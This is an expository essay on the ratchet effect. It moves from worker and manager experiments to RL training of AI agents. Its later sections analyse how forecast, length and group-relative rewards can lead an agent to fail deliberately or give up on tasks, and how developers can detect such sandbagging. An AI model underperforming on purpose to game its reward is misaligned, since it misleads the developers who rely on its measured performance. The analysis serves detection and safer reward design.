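In most of the budgeting experiments, one round's output had no effect on the next round's target. In a company, it often affects later targets, so a worker can lose later pay by doing well now. Stanley Mathewson collected examples from American workplaces in 1931. In one department of a tyre plant, piece workers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the employer immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would pay at most $7 a day, and they deliberately kept their output to that level.

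Cutting a piece rate affects a worker in much the same way as raising her target, because she has to produce more to earn the same pay after either change.

### When holding back pays

The standard account of the ratchet effect has five conditions:

- the employer pays the worker against a target
- the employer raises the target after good results
- the employer can't commit in advance not to do so
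- the worker knows more than the employer about what she can do
- the worker puts enough weight on later pay.

Suppose a worker can make 10 units a year comfortably, or 14 by working harder. The extra effort is as unpleasant to her as losing 2 in pay. Her employer pays a salary of 10, plus 1 for each unit above her target and minus 1 for each unit below it. Her first target is 10, and her second-year target will be whatever she makes in the first year.

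If she makes 14 in both years, she gets 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 in the first year. Her target then rises to 14, so she gets only 10 − 2 = 8 in the second. If she makes 10 in the first year and 14 in the second, she gets 10 and then 12. Holding back in the first year is therefore worth a total of 22 to her, compared with 20 for working hard in both years.

The other rows of the table each remove one condition.

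| Situation | Works hard in both years | Holds back in year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five conditions hold | 20 | 22 |
| No target: the employer pays 1 for every unit | 24 | 22 |
| The target stays at 10 | 24 | 22 |
| The employer fixes the second target at 12 in advance | 22 | 20 |
| The employer already knows she can make 14 and sets that target in both years | 16 | 14 |
| She will leave after the first year | 12 | 10 |

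Removing any one of the conditions makes hard work the better choice. If the employer fixes the second target in advance, the target still goes up, but nothing the worker does in the first year can change it. If the employer already knows her ability, she can't hide it by holding back, so she works hard and earns the least of any two-year case.

The worker can also have reason to hold back when the employer adds only part of her extra output to the next target, or when she cares less about next year's pay than this year's. Let λ be the share the employer adds, and let d be the weight she puts on next year's pay relative to this year's. An extra unit of output in the first year earns her 1, takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay, and reduces her later pay by an amount she values at λd. She therefore holds back if λd is above 0.5. If she values both years equally, she works hard as long as the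 employer adds less than half of her extra output to the target.

### Targets that follow past output

Weitzman modelled the ratchet in 1980 as a problem with many periods, in which targets follow past output by a known rule. A simple rule of this kind raises the target each period by a share λ of the amount by which output exceeded it. One extra unit now then raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. With an interest rate of r per period, these later losses are worth λ/(r + λ) of the bonus today, so the worker keeps only

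r/(r + λ)

of the bonus she appears to earn. The table shows how little that can be.

| Share of the excess added to the target | Yearly targets, r = 10% | Monthly targets, r = 0.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 100% | 9% | 1% |

If an employer revises targets every month, the worker has almost no reason to make an extra unit, even if each revision is small. The calculation also shows that a public rule does not solve the problem. The planner here commits to the rule, but the rule itself raises the enterprise's target after good results.

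According to *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* that revising targets is generally better than keeping them fixed, despite the ratchet effect. The planner can learn something about what the enterprise can do from its past output, and a target that ignores this information may become trivial or impossible to meet.

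A truth-inducing scheme such as Weitzman's 1976 formula does not help by itself either. Suppose the planners set next year's provisional target equal to this year's output, and apply the formula to the worker in the example, with 1 for each promised unit. She ends up with 20 if she names and makes 14 in both years, but with 22, as before, if she names and makes 10 in the first year and 14 in the second. Her forecasts are accurate in both cases, so the scheme can make her forecast her output honestly and still let her hide how much she is able to make. Chow, Cooper and Haddad combined pay schemes of this kind with rising targets in a multi-period experiment in 1991.

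### Do managers always hold back?

Managers do not necessarily hold back to avoid a higher target. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, dispute the conventional view that managers facing a ratchet will understate their capacity by producing less than they could. Their manager gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, find that under the orthodox Soviet scheme the ratchet typically, but not always, keeps output below capacity.

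A small example shows why a manager may have no reason to hold back. Suppose a factory can make 12 units every year without special effort. The manager earns 10 for reaching the target and 1 for each unit above it. The target starts at 8, and after each year the planner raises it to the highest output so far. If the factory makes 12 units from the start, the manager earns 14 in the first year and 10 in each later year. If it makes 9 units in the first year and one more each year until it reaches 12, she earns 11 a year for four years and then 10. She earns 44 over the first four years either way, but she gets more of it in the first year if the factory makes 12 units from the start.

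The answer changes if good years are partly luck. Suppose the factory can make 12 units in a good year but only 10 in an ordinary one. A manager who makes 12 once will miss her target, and lose the fixed bonus of 10, in every later ordinary year. She does better if she never makes more than 10. In this example, holding back is worthwhile only if extra effort is a burden or output is unreliable, and most real work has some of both.

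### Able firms that imitate less able ones

Weitzman and Holmstrom took the revision rule as given. Freixas and colleagues asked what happens if the planner can't commit to a rule and instead sets the best terms it can each period, given what it has learned.

In their model, a firm is either more or less productive, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a lump sum (which can be negative) plus a bonus for each unit. The planner wants both kinds of firm to operate, so it sets the lump sum so that the less productive firm just breaks even. A more productive firm then makes a profit on the same terms. But if it reveals itself by producing a lot in the first period, the planner will adjust the lump sum in the second period to take away the whole profit.

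The productive firm therefore weighs what it loses now by producing only as much as a less productive firm would against the later profit it protects. Suppose, for example, that making y units costs y²/2 divided by the firm's productivity, the bonus is 1 per unit, and the less productive firm has a productivity of 1.

| Productivity of the able firm | Cost of imitating now | Later profit protected | Next period's weight above which full honesty breaks down |
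| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The third column assumes that the low output convinces the planner completely. If able firms always imitated, the planner would know that some low output came from them and would offer a less generous bonus, so the protected profit would be smaller. Freixas and colleagues find that able firms always imitate if the cost is below this smaller profit, never imitate if it is above the larger profit in the third column, and imitate some of the time if it is in between.

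Imitation is most tempting when the two firms are nearly alike. Halving the difference between them roughly halves the profit at stake but cuts the cost of imitating to about a quarter. In practice, ability varies by degrees, so nearly every firm has a slightly less able one to imitate. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a continuous range of abilities and concluded that without commitment, different firms are very likely to produce the same output.

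The planner can discourage an able firm from imitating a less productive one by paying a higher bonus in the first period, so that imitating costs the able firm more. Freixas and colleagues show that if the cost of imitating rises with the bonus, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be without a second period. The planner can also offer first-period terms under which a less productive firm would choose not to operate. An able firm would then have to produce nothing to pass as a less productive one. In some cases this is the best policy, even though the planner would want both firms to operate if there were only one period.

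Commitment would be better still, because a planner who can commit can always announce the plan it would have followed anyway. Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners don't commit. A promise may not be credible if the planner is free to break it, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Writing detailed plans for many firms years ahead is expensive. The planner may also learn other things about the firm in the meantime, and a full commitment would have to specify how the planner would use each one.

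The ratchet effect can arise even if the worker has no private knowledge of her own talent. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the problem to learning combined with effort that the employer can't observe. For example, if a firm installs new equipment and output is low, the employer can't tell whether the job is hard or the worker is taking it easy. The worker can use this uncertainty to get a lower target.

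### What competition does

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) tested the theory with 159 students in France. Some played firms that owned a food stand, and others played talented workers who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the total. The firm charged a low rent for the first week, saw how much the worker produced, and then chose a low or high rent for the next two weeks.

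A talented worker who produced a lot in the first week earned 35. If the firm then charged the high rent, she could earn only 34 over the next two weeks, for a total of 69. A talented worker who produced little in the first week earned 22.5, but if the firm mistook her for a less talented worker and charged the low rent, she earned 70 over the next two weeks, for a total of 92.5.

When the game lasted only one week, talented workers in the first group chose the low output 4% of the time. With the extra two weeks, they chose it 61% of the time. Holding back was the better choice because firms charged the high rent to 92% of workers who had produced a lot and 12% of those who had produced little. At those rates, holding back was worth about 88 and working hard about 72. Still, four of the 14 talented workers in this group produced a lot every time.

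Charness and colleagues then let workers and firms change partners.

| Market | Talented workers who held back | High rent after high output | High rent after low output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm for each worker, no switching | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 94% | 46% |

When two firms competed for each worker, a firm that charged the high rent usually lost its worker to the other. Talented workers who had shown their ability still received at least one low-rent offer 97% of the time, so they had no reason to hide it.

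When workers were plentiful, firms did exploit talented workers, but holding back also became rare because a low first-week output no longer protected them. After a low output, the firm turned to the other worker first in 37% of cases, and it still charged the high rent almost half the time. A worker who may not keep the job gains little by giving up earnings now to get better terms later. One participant accounted for 11 of the 19 times that anyone held back.

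Charness and colleagues review two earlier experiments on the ratchet effect, which reached different results. Chaudhuri found little sign of it in 1998, perhaps because the game was complicated and had no realistic setting. Most participants revealed their type immediately, and principals often failed to take advantage of this. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu found the effect in 1999 with students and Chinese factory managers playing for high stakes, but the players needed time to learn what revealing their ability would cost them.

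### Individual and group targets

Participants in those experiments chose their output from a menu, but Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had students at Texas Tech University do real work, stuffing fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period. In the second period, the rate stayed the same in the baseline condition, while in another condition it fell to 10 cents for anyone who had finished more than 29 envelopes in the first.

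Students in the baseline condition averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. Someone working at those speeds would earn $11.39 if they triggered the cut, but $14.74 if they stopped at 29 in the first period and kept the full rate. The quickest baseline workers finished 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second. Even someone that fast would earn more by stopping at 29 in the first period ($18.40) than by working at full speed in both ($17.10).

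Cardella and Depew also tested a group rule that cut the rate for all seven people in a session if at least four of them made more than 29. In one version, the group first had three minutes to talk in private.

| Condition | Average output, first period | Made 29 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate stays the same | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on the group | 33.5 | 29% |
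| Cut depends on the group, which talks first | 31.7 | 53% |

Under the individual rule, 36% of people finished exactly 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2% in the baseline, so they almost certainly stopped on purpose. Under the group rule without discussion, output was close to the baseline. Each person could hope that others would hold back, and if everyone relied on others to do so, output would not fall.

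Discussion restored the effect, although it didn't change the payments. Everyone worked behind a screen and the experimenter counted the envelopes in private, so people could secretly break an agreement, but many still kept to 29 envelopes. The fall in average output from the baseline is only weakly significant, but the median clearly fell, from 34 to 29.

Students who held back also improved less in the second period, because they had practised less. An employer may therefore lose output even after the worker has stopped holding back.

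The experimenters announced the threshold and the cut beforehand, and no manager had to decide whether to impose the cut. The results are therefore strong evidence about how people respond when they know good work will be penalized, but they don't show how often employers penalize it.

### Tree planters and salespeople

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how firmly a tree-planting firm committed to its piece rate. The firm normally inspects each block of land, sets a rate based on how hard the ground is to plant, and keeps that rate until the block is finished. On two blocks, the manager told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the land properly. They would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate on a similar block they had already planted. If they planted fewer trees per day over the first two or three days than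 they had on that earlier block, he would raise the rate, including for the trees already planted. He had in fact chosen the pairs of blocks to be equally difficult. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

| Block | Planters | Planned days | Trees a day, rate fixed | Trees a day, rate open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 15 | 5 | 1,667 | 1,566 |
| Long | 8 | 10 | 1,821 | 1,246 |

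On the short block, the drop is statistically reliable only after adjusting for the weather. The adjusted drop is 266 trees a day, or about 15%. On the long block, it is 571 trees a day. Bellemare and Shearer report this as almost 40%, using a baseline from their regression, but it is about 31% of what the planters had averaged at the fixed rate. The pooled drop for both blocks is 19%.

The manager then raised the rate to 20 cents. Even at the new rate, planters on the long block earned about $42 a day less during the three trial days than they had at the fixed rate, but they earned about $39 a day more afterwards. Over the ten planned days, each earned roughly $140 more while planting fewer trees. A shorter block leaves fewer days to benefit from a higher rate, which would explain why its planters held back less. This supports the theory that moving workers between jobs weakens the ratchet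 effect.

Talking among the planters may also have contributed to the drop in output. On the short block, almost all of the drop came on the second day, after the 15 planters had had an evening to discuss the situation. On the long block, which had only eight planters, output fell from the first day. Planters there also stayed below their earlier output after the rate went up. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that they may not have wanted to reveal that they had misled the firm, though people may also ease off once they have earned what they aimed for.

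The experiment had only two blocks and 23 places on the crews, so the exact percentages should be read with caution. It also tested whether workers would underperform to get a better rate, not to avoid a worse one. The incentive is the same in both cases, but people may feel differently about them.

Salespeople at a Chilean drinks company responded similarly to monthly sales goals. *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, by Brahm and Poblete, reports a field experiment that varied the goals of 53 of them so that effort paid more for some products than for others. Salespeople who did not expect their results to affect later goals sold more of the products with the stronger incentive, while those who expected strong ratcheting sold less of them. A manager who saw only the sales figures might conclude that the incentive had failed or that demand was weak.

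Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used a reorganisation of the salesforce at a large Chilean drinks producer to estimate how much ratcheting reduces sales. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, a typical difference between salespeople, raised sales by 19% on average. The same change in ratcheting had a larger effect at some levels than at others. Bojilov and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier field studies, which looked at different levels of ratcheting, reached mixed results.

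Cardella and Depew cite Allen and Lueck (1999), who found almost no signs of ratcheting in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. But they also cite Macartney (2016), who found falls in student performance that fit a model of teachers holding back when bonuses depend on beating a target.

### Targets that rise more slowly than results

In the two-period example, the employer adds all of the worker's extra output to her next target. If the employer adds only 40% of it, making 14 in the first year raises the target from 10 to 11.6. Working hard in both years is then worth 22.4 to her, compared with 22 for holding back. The ratchet still takes away most of what she gains from hard work in the first year, but she now does better by working hard than by holding back.

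Many firms seem to let managers keep part of the gain from good results. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of senior managers, from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good results, as earlier studies had found, but managers who had done well also tended to find their next target easier than the previous one. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis that the ratchet effect undermines these managers' incentives. They also show that earlier tests could indicate a ratchet effect where there was none, because a higher target can be easier to meet. For example, if a manager has found a lasting way to sell 20% more, a target that is 10% higher is easier for her than the old one was.

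However, the manager who can now sell 20% more might have had an even easier target if she had hidden the improvement. The surveys record only the target she got after a good year, not the one she would have got after holding back. They are good evidence that employers don't take back the whole gain, which matters most for whether hard work is rewarded, but weaker evidence that managers lose nothing by revealing what they can do.

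The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about the future and where long-term commitments were more credible. Private information should make holding back more attractive without commitment, but a manager whose employer makes credible commitments can reveal good news and expect to keep some of the benefit. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports that Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill also found employees were more willing to keep working hard after reaching a target if they trusted their managers not to use the result unfairly.

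An employer can also use colleagues' results when raising a worker's target. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) provides theory and evidence that including peers' past performance in a target weakens the ratchet effect. Suppose the employer in the example raises a worker's target by 40% of her own extra output plus 60% of her colleagues' average extra output. If everyone works hard, every target rises to 14, just as under the full ratchet. But each worker controls only 40% of the rise in her own target, so she does better by working hard whatever the others do. The colleagues would still gain as a group by holding back together, and Cardella and Depew's students arranged something similar within three minutes.

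Workers may also fail to notice the link between results and targets. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, in *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, ran two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers whose pay followed a complicated formula. Incentives strongly affected the workers' effort, but the ratchet effect was very small. The published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (2025), concludes that workers overlooked some features of the scheme and so worked harder than was in their own interest. Whether they overlooked a feature depended partly on the contract and partly on their cognitive ability.

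## Where the comparison with human workers breaks down

The warehouse workers held back little because they overlooked the effect good results would have on their pay. An agent in ordinary training has a simpler reason not to hold back, because its reward for an episode depends only on that episode. In the two-year example, this means the weight on next year's pay is zero, so the agent gains nothing by holding back to keep later targets low, however fast they rise.

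Deliberate failure remains a problem after this change, because an agent can gain from it within a single episode. Whether budgetary slack remains a problem depends on how the developer uses the forecast. A proper scoring rule penalizes understatement, but a developer who rewarded an agent for beating its own forecast, say by y − q, would give it the same incentive to forecast low that the sales manager has.

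### A standard that rises with the model

Group-based training looks a lot like a ratchet, in which an employer raises a worker's target after her performance improves. The training measures each attempt against the group's average reward, so a success earns less as the agent gets better. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, a success scores about +0.6 and a failure −0.4. Once it succeeds 80% of the time, a success scores +0.2 and a failure −0.8.

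However, a success still scores 1 more than a failure, and this gap is what drives training. Write R for the reward, b for the baseline that the algorithm subtracts, and π(a) for the probability that the policy makes attempt a. The average update to the model is

E[(R − b)∇ log π(a)],

where ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes attempt a more likely. The baseline contributes −b times the average of ∇ log π(a). That average is zero, because

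Σ π(a)∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together.

The cancellation is easier to see with two options. Suppose a single adjustable number (a logit) sets the chance h that the agent holds back. Holding back earns H on average and trying earns T. The two options contribute h(1 − h)(H − b) and −h(1 − h)(T − b) to the update, which add up to

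h(1 − h)(H − T).

The baseline no longer affects the result. If H is 0.25 and T is 0.40, training discourages holding back whether the baseline is 0.1 or 0.9.

In practice, the group's average includes the attempt being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only shrinks the update, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight. Some versions also discard groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this biases the estimated value of a correct answer, although a success still scores above a failure in the remaining groups.

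If all eight attempts in a group held back, they would lower their own average, as Cardella and Depew's students did by agreement. But the algorithm compares attempts only within a group, so it would not reinforce holding back. It also gives an attempt no credit for lowering the averages of later groups. A developer may well make tasks harder as the model improves, and can't credibly promise not to, but this doesn't matter as long as each attempt is rewarded only for its own result.

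### What dividing by the spread changes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an attempt can earn only 1 or 0, this changes how much each task counts, but success still earns a higher score than failure. Bay and Yearick show that, with large groups, a small gain in a task's success rate p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

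Forecast rewards take many values, and dividing them by their spread can distort them badly. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no events using the logarithmic score. In a simulation, models trained with the division gave the lowest available forecast to every event with a probability below 50% and the highest to every event above 50%. Their calibration error was 0.239, versus 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B forecast the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

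The distortion arises because all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose most of them are well above 0.5. If the event doesn't happen, their penalties vary widely, so dividing by the spread shrinks the extra penalty for the most confident forecasts. If it does happen, their rewards are close together, so dividing by the spread enlarges the extra reward for confidence.

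An agent's live attempts each have their own result, which should weaken this effect. But when a developer trains forecasts on recordings, all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same recorded ending. In Hathidara's comparison of two algorithms on WebShop recordings, discrimination was 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs with GRPO, and 0.80 and 0.88 with a method that subtracts the average of the other attempts and doesn't divide. Without the division, the two methods would differ only by a constant factor, so the division is a plausible cause if Hathidara's GRPO runs included it. A developer whose agent gives many forecasts near zero should check for this before suspecting a strategy.

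### When attempts affect each other's rewards

The baseline argument holds only if each attempt's reward depends on that attempt alone, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. To maximise the group's total reward, training should count an attempt's effect on the other attempts' rewards in full. Subtracting the group's average gives that effect a weight of −1/(K − 1) instead, where K is the group size, so training favours attempts that lower the others' rewards.

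Gao and colleagues rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for matching the mix of answers people gave in opinion surveys. With two attempts per question, ordinary group training pushed the model towards the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method cut the error to 0.08.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scores a stated confidence by its distance from a blend of the attempt's own result and the group's success rate. Suppose a developer used the group's success rate alone and let this reward train the whole attempt. If all eight forecasts in a group are too low, one more success adds 1/8 to every forecast's error. Every reward in the group then falls by the same amount, so subtracting the group's average reward cancels the drop, and the successful attempt is not penalized for succeeding.

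An attempt with a low forecast can still gain by failing if the other seven forecasts are too high, because failure improves its own forecast's score and worsens theirs. The gain is then about 0.25, compared with up to 1 if the developer scores each forecast against that attempt's own result. Scoring against the group's success rate therefore weakens the incentive to fail, but the developer must still reward correctness to give the agent a reason to succeed.

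### Work costs nothing until the developer charges for it

Workers hold back partly because extra work is tiring. Language models show little sign of a similar reluctance. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents recognised when a search had returned nothing useful, but they kept searching. Neither their own judgments nor what the researchers told them made them stop, although Llama 3.1 8B partly followed a stated rule. The preference for shorter lists that Wang and colleagues found could be a sign of such reluctance, but it may instead reflect the higher chance of error in a long list.

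Developers often penalize long answers and extra commands because they are expensive to run. The agent then has a reason to give up on tasks it is unlikely to complete, as the earlier calculation with a penalty for trying showed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *To Think or Not to Think*. An answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the fraction of the maximum length it used. The penalty applied equally to right and wrong answers, so a model that expected to fail could score best by giving a short answer.

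Qwen3-4B did not learn to do that. At first its answers became shorter while accuracy held up. Later the average length rose again, mostly because wrong answers grew longer. He, Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the penalty damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution, which led to invalid or incoherent text. A long wrong answer receives the lowest reward, so the decline was not a strategy for increasing reward.

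Other agents did find the low-effort option. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports tests of an earlier method, OTC-PO, that rewards agents for making fewer tool calls, such as searches. After 300 training steps, a 27-billion-parameter model was making about one call per 100 attempts. Models with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters did not show this near-total drop in tool use.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula that penalizes only correct answers for their length. This removes the advantage of failing quickly if the developer rewards correctness alone. If the developer adds a Brier term, however, a length penalty of c reduces the correctness reward from 1 to 1 − c, and the agent scores higher by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success is below c. The developer can prevent this by raising the correctness reward by the largest possible length penalty.

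*Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalised the relative length of correct answers and centred the penalty on the group's average, so that only better accuracy could raise the group's total reward. The penalty could still lead the model to give up accuracy for shorter reasoning. The policy-gradient formula suggests that this happens because shorter answers still score higher than longer ones after the algorithm subtracts an average from both.

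### Running the same agent again

A developer can restore an agent to its starting state and rerun it on the same task as often as the budget allows, which an employer can't do with a worker. The BigMath data that Bay and Yearick analyse include a success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on each of 215,608 problems, based on 64 attempts per problem. With 64 attempts, an estimated success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

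Repeated runs show how often the agent succeeds, which may be less often than it could. If it has learned to give up on the payment bug, it will give up in every run. The developer therefore needs a comparison, such as a copy trained only for correctness or the same agent when nobody asks it for a forecast.

Suppose the comparison copy fixes the bug in 40% of attempts. If the other agent has learned to fail every time, ten attempts are enough to show it, because an agent with a 40% chance would fail all ten only 0.6% of the time. A partial drop takes more work to detect. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each agent needs roughly

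n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

attempts.

| Comparison copy succeeds | Agent under test succeeds | Attempts needed for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 30 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 40% | 30% | 350 |
| 40% | 35% | 1,500 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |

Detecting a halving of the success rate takes 80 attempts if the rate starts at 40%, but 430 if it starts at 10%. Deliberate failure is most likely to benefit an agent on hard tasks, so the check requires more attempts where the developer needs it most. The attempts can be spread across tasks. For example, eight attempts at each of 44 tasks make 352, and if both agents attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

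The developer should sort tasks into easy and hard using separate runs of the comparison copy. If she used the tested agent's own success rates, an easy task that the agent had given up on would look hard.

Asking for a forecast can lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3-8B model averaged 49.0% accuracy on maths problems when they read its confidence from its output probabilities, but 46.4% when they had it state its confidence in words. For a version trained only for correctness, the figures were 60.4% and 57.4%. Neither version had been rewarded for accurate forecasts, so a drop of about three points is not evidence of deliberate failure.

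A better test runs both copies with and without a request for a forecast. If the correctness-trained copy loses three points when asked and the forecast-trained one loses fifteen, the developer needs to explain the extra twelve. Equal results with and without a request would not show that the agent was trying, though, because a habit of giving up could persist when nobody asks for a forecast. In that case, the developer should compare the two copies' scores. A third copy, trained with a safe forecast reward, would help distinguish deliberate failure from the slower learning that some safe rewards also caused.

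Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, take the opposite view of private information. They point out that an agent may have read things its supervisor has not, that its weights are hard to interpret, and that it may not reveal its reasoning. They conclude that economists' models of hidden information and hidden effort apply to AI agents too.

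That fairly describes a supervising program that receives one report from one run. But a developer who can repeat the run can estimate the agent's success rate without reading its reasoning. The argument is stronger when nobody can repeat the task, such as a negotiation with a real customer, or when the principal is a company that rents the model. Such a company can usually rerun the agent, but it may not be able to train a comparison copy.

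### Keeping the forecast reward away from the work

When a worker is paid both for her work and for forecasting her own output, both payments influence everything she does. With an AI agent, the developer can choose which part of the agent's output each reward trains.

Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward trained only the text before the marker, and the forecast reward trained only the confidence. Answering "Unknown" could still make a forecast of 0 come true, but the forecast reward would not reinforce that answer. The table compares this method with training for correctness alone and with Damani and colleagues' joint reward. The averages cover five sets of maths problems, including AIME24, which has 30 competition problems.

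| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME24 | Average calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only, confidence stated | 57.4% | 40.0% | 0.372 |
| Joint reward | 56.5% | 32.8% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 41.6% | 0.128 |

When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between rewards but kept the rest of their method, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 31.4% with separate rewards, 26.7% with the joint reward and 32.0% with a reward for correctness only.

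The lower accuracy under the joint reward is probably not deliberate failure, because that reward has L = 1, so failing never scores higher than succeeding. Ma and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the two goals. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so training a model to give more of them also raises its confidence, even when it is overconfident and needs to become less so. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with the same reward. The results may differ partly because Ma and colleagues' method divides by the spread of rewards and Damani and colleagues' method did not, and partly because the two studies used different models and problems.

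The forecast and the answer still come from the same weights, so training one can change the other. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% when they trained the confidence on text that the current model had not produced. They suggest that this training interfered with reasoning the model had already learned. Separate rewards remove the incentive to fail, but they don't prevent this kind of accidental damage. The developer can detect it only by continuing to measure accuracy.

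Separation also works less well for forecasts made before the task. If a low forecast in the transcript leads the agent to abandon a search early, the attempt fails and the forecast reward reinforces the low forecast, even though it doesn't train the search itself. Low forecasts then become more common, and more searches end early. The correctness reward would work against this by favouring attempts that continue despite a low forecast.

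Training on recorded results avoids that problem. *StopLoss* (2026) goes further and trains a separate monitor on completed runs, leaving the agent unchanged, so the training can't teach the agent to fail. The monitor reads the step number and the three most recent actions and their results, and it halts the run if failure looks likely enough. But if a developer later counted halted runs as failures and trained the monitor on them, the monitor would learn to confirm its own forecasts.

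A separate predictor may also be worse than the agent itself at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right, using statistics from the text it generated. On AIME24, the classifier's discrimination was 0.64, while the stated confidence of the model trained with separate rewards scored 0.91.

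### Learning by trial

Cardella and Depew's students knew the pay rule, so they could work out the best response before they began. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, so the model may not learn a strategy that would earn more reward because it never tries it.

In the two-option case, a rare behaviour spreads slowly because the push towards it is h(1 − h) times the extra reward it earns, where h is how often the agent already does it. If the agent gives up in 1% of attempts, the push towards giving up is about 25 times weaker than if it gives up in half of them. A rare enough behaviour may never appear at all. Tan and colleagues drew about 256,000 answers from each model over 500 steps. In that many answers, a behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about 256 times, but one with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never appear.

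An agent can easily discover giving up by trial and error, since "Unknown" is a common answer. Holding back to protect later targets would be much harder to discover this way, even if it increased the agent's total reward. The agent would have to do worse over many episodes before it benefited, and the learning algorithm would then have to attribute the benefit to those earlier episodes.

Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by He, Zhou and colleagues, concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach, and does not teach it new ways of reasoning. If so, a model's behavior before that training strongly influences which incentives it will exploit. That fits Tan and colleagues' results, in which a model exploited the same unsafe reward on some sets of questions but not on others. An agent's failure to exploit a reward is therefore weak evidence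 that the reward is safe.

A manager who builds slack usually knows she is doing it and might admit it, as most of those in Onsi's study did. A model can learn to give up without ever reasoning about its reward, so looking for a plan in its written reasoning may turn up nothing. Success rates are better evidence of underperformance.

The difference between agents and people may shrink as models improve. A capable agent that learns how the developer will score it could work out that failing earns a higher score and try it in one attempt, which training would then reinforce. Tan and colleagues didn't give their models the scoring formula, so their experiments can't show whether this happens. In the OTC-PO runs, only the largest model stopped using its tools. One method at three sizes is too little evidence of a trend, but a reward that looked safe with a small model is worth testing again with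 a larger one.

### Reluctance to lie

In the budgeting experiments, people often gave up money to avoid making a false statement, though less so when they had practised or when nobody could see. This reluctance applies to slack, where the stated figure is false, but it offers little protection against deliberate failure, where the forecast is true.

Honesty would matter more if the developer asked how likely the agent would be to succeed with its best effort. An agent that plans to give up can truthfully forecast 0, but it can't truthfully say that its best effort would have no chance. This answer is hard to reward, though, because the result doesn't show whether it was accurate unless the agent tries its best.

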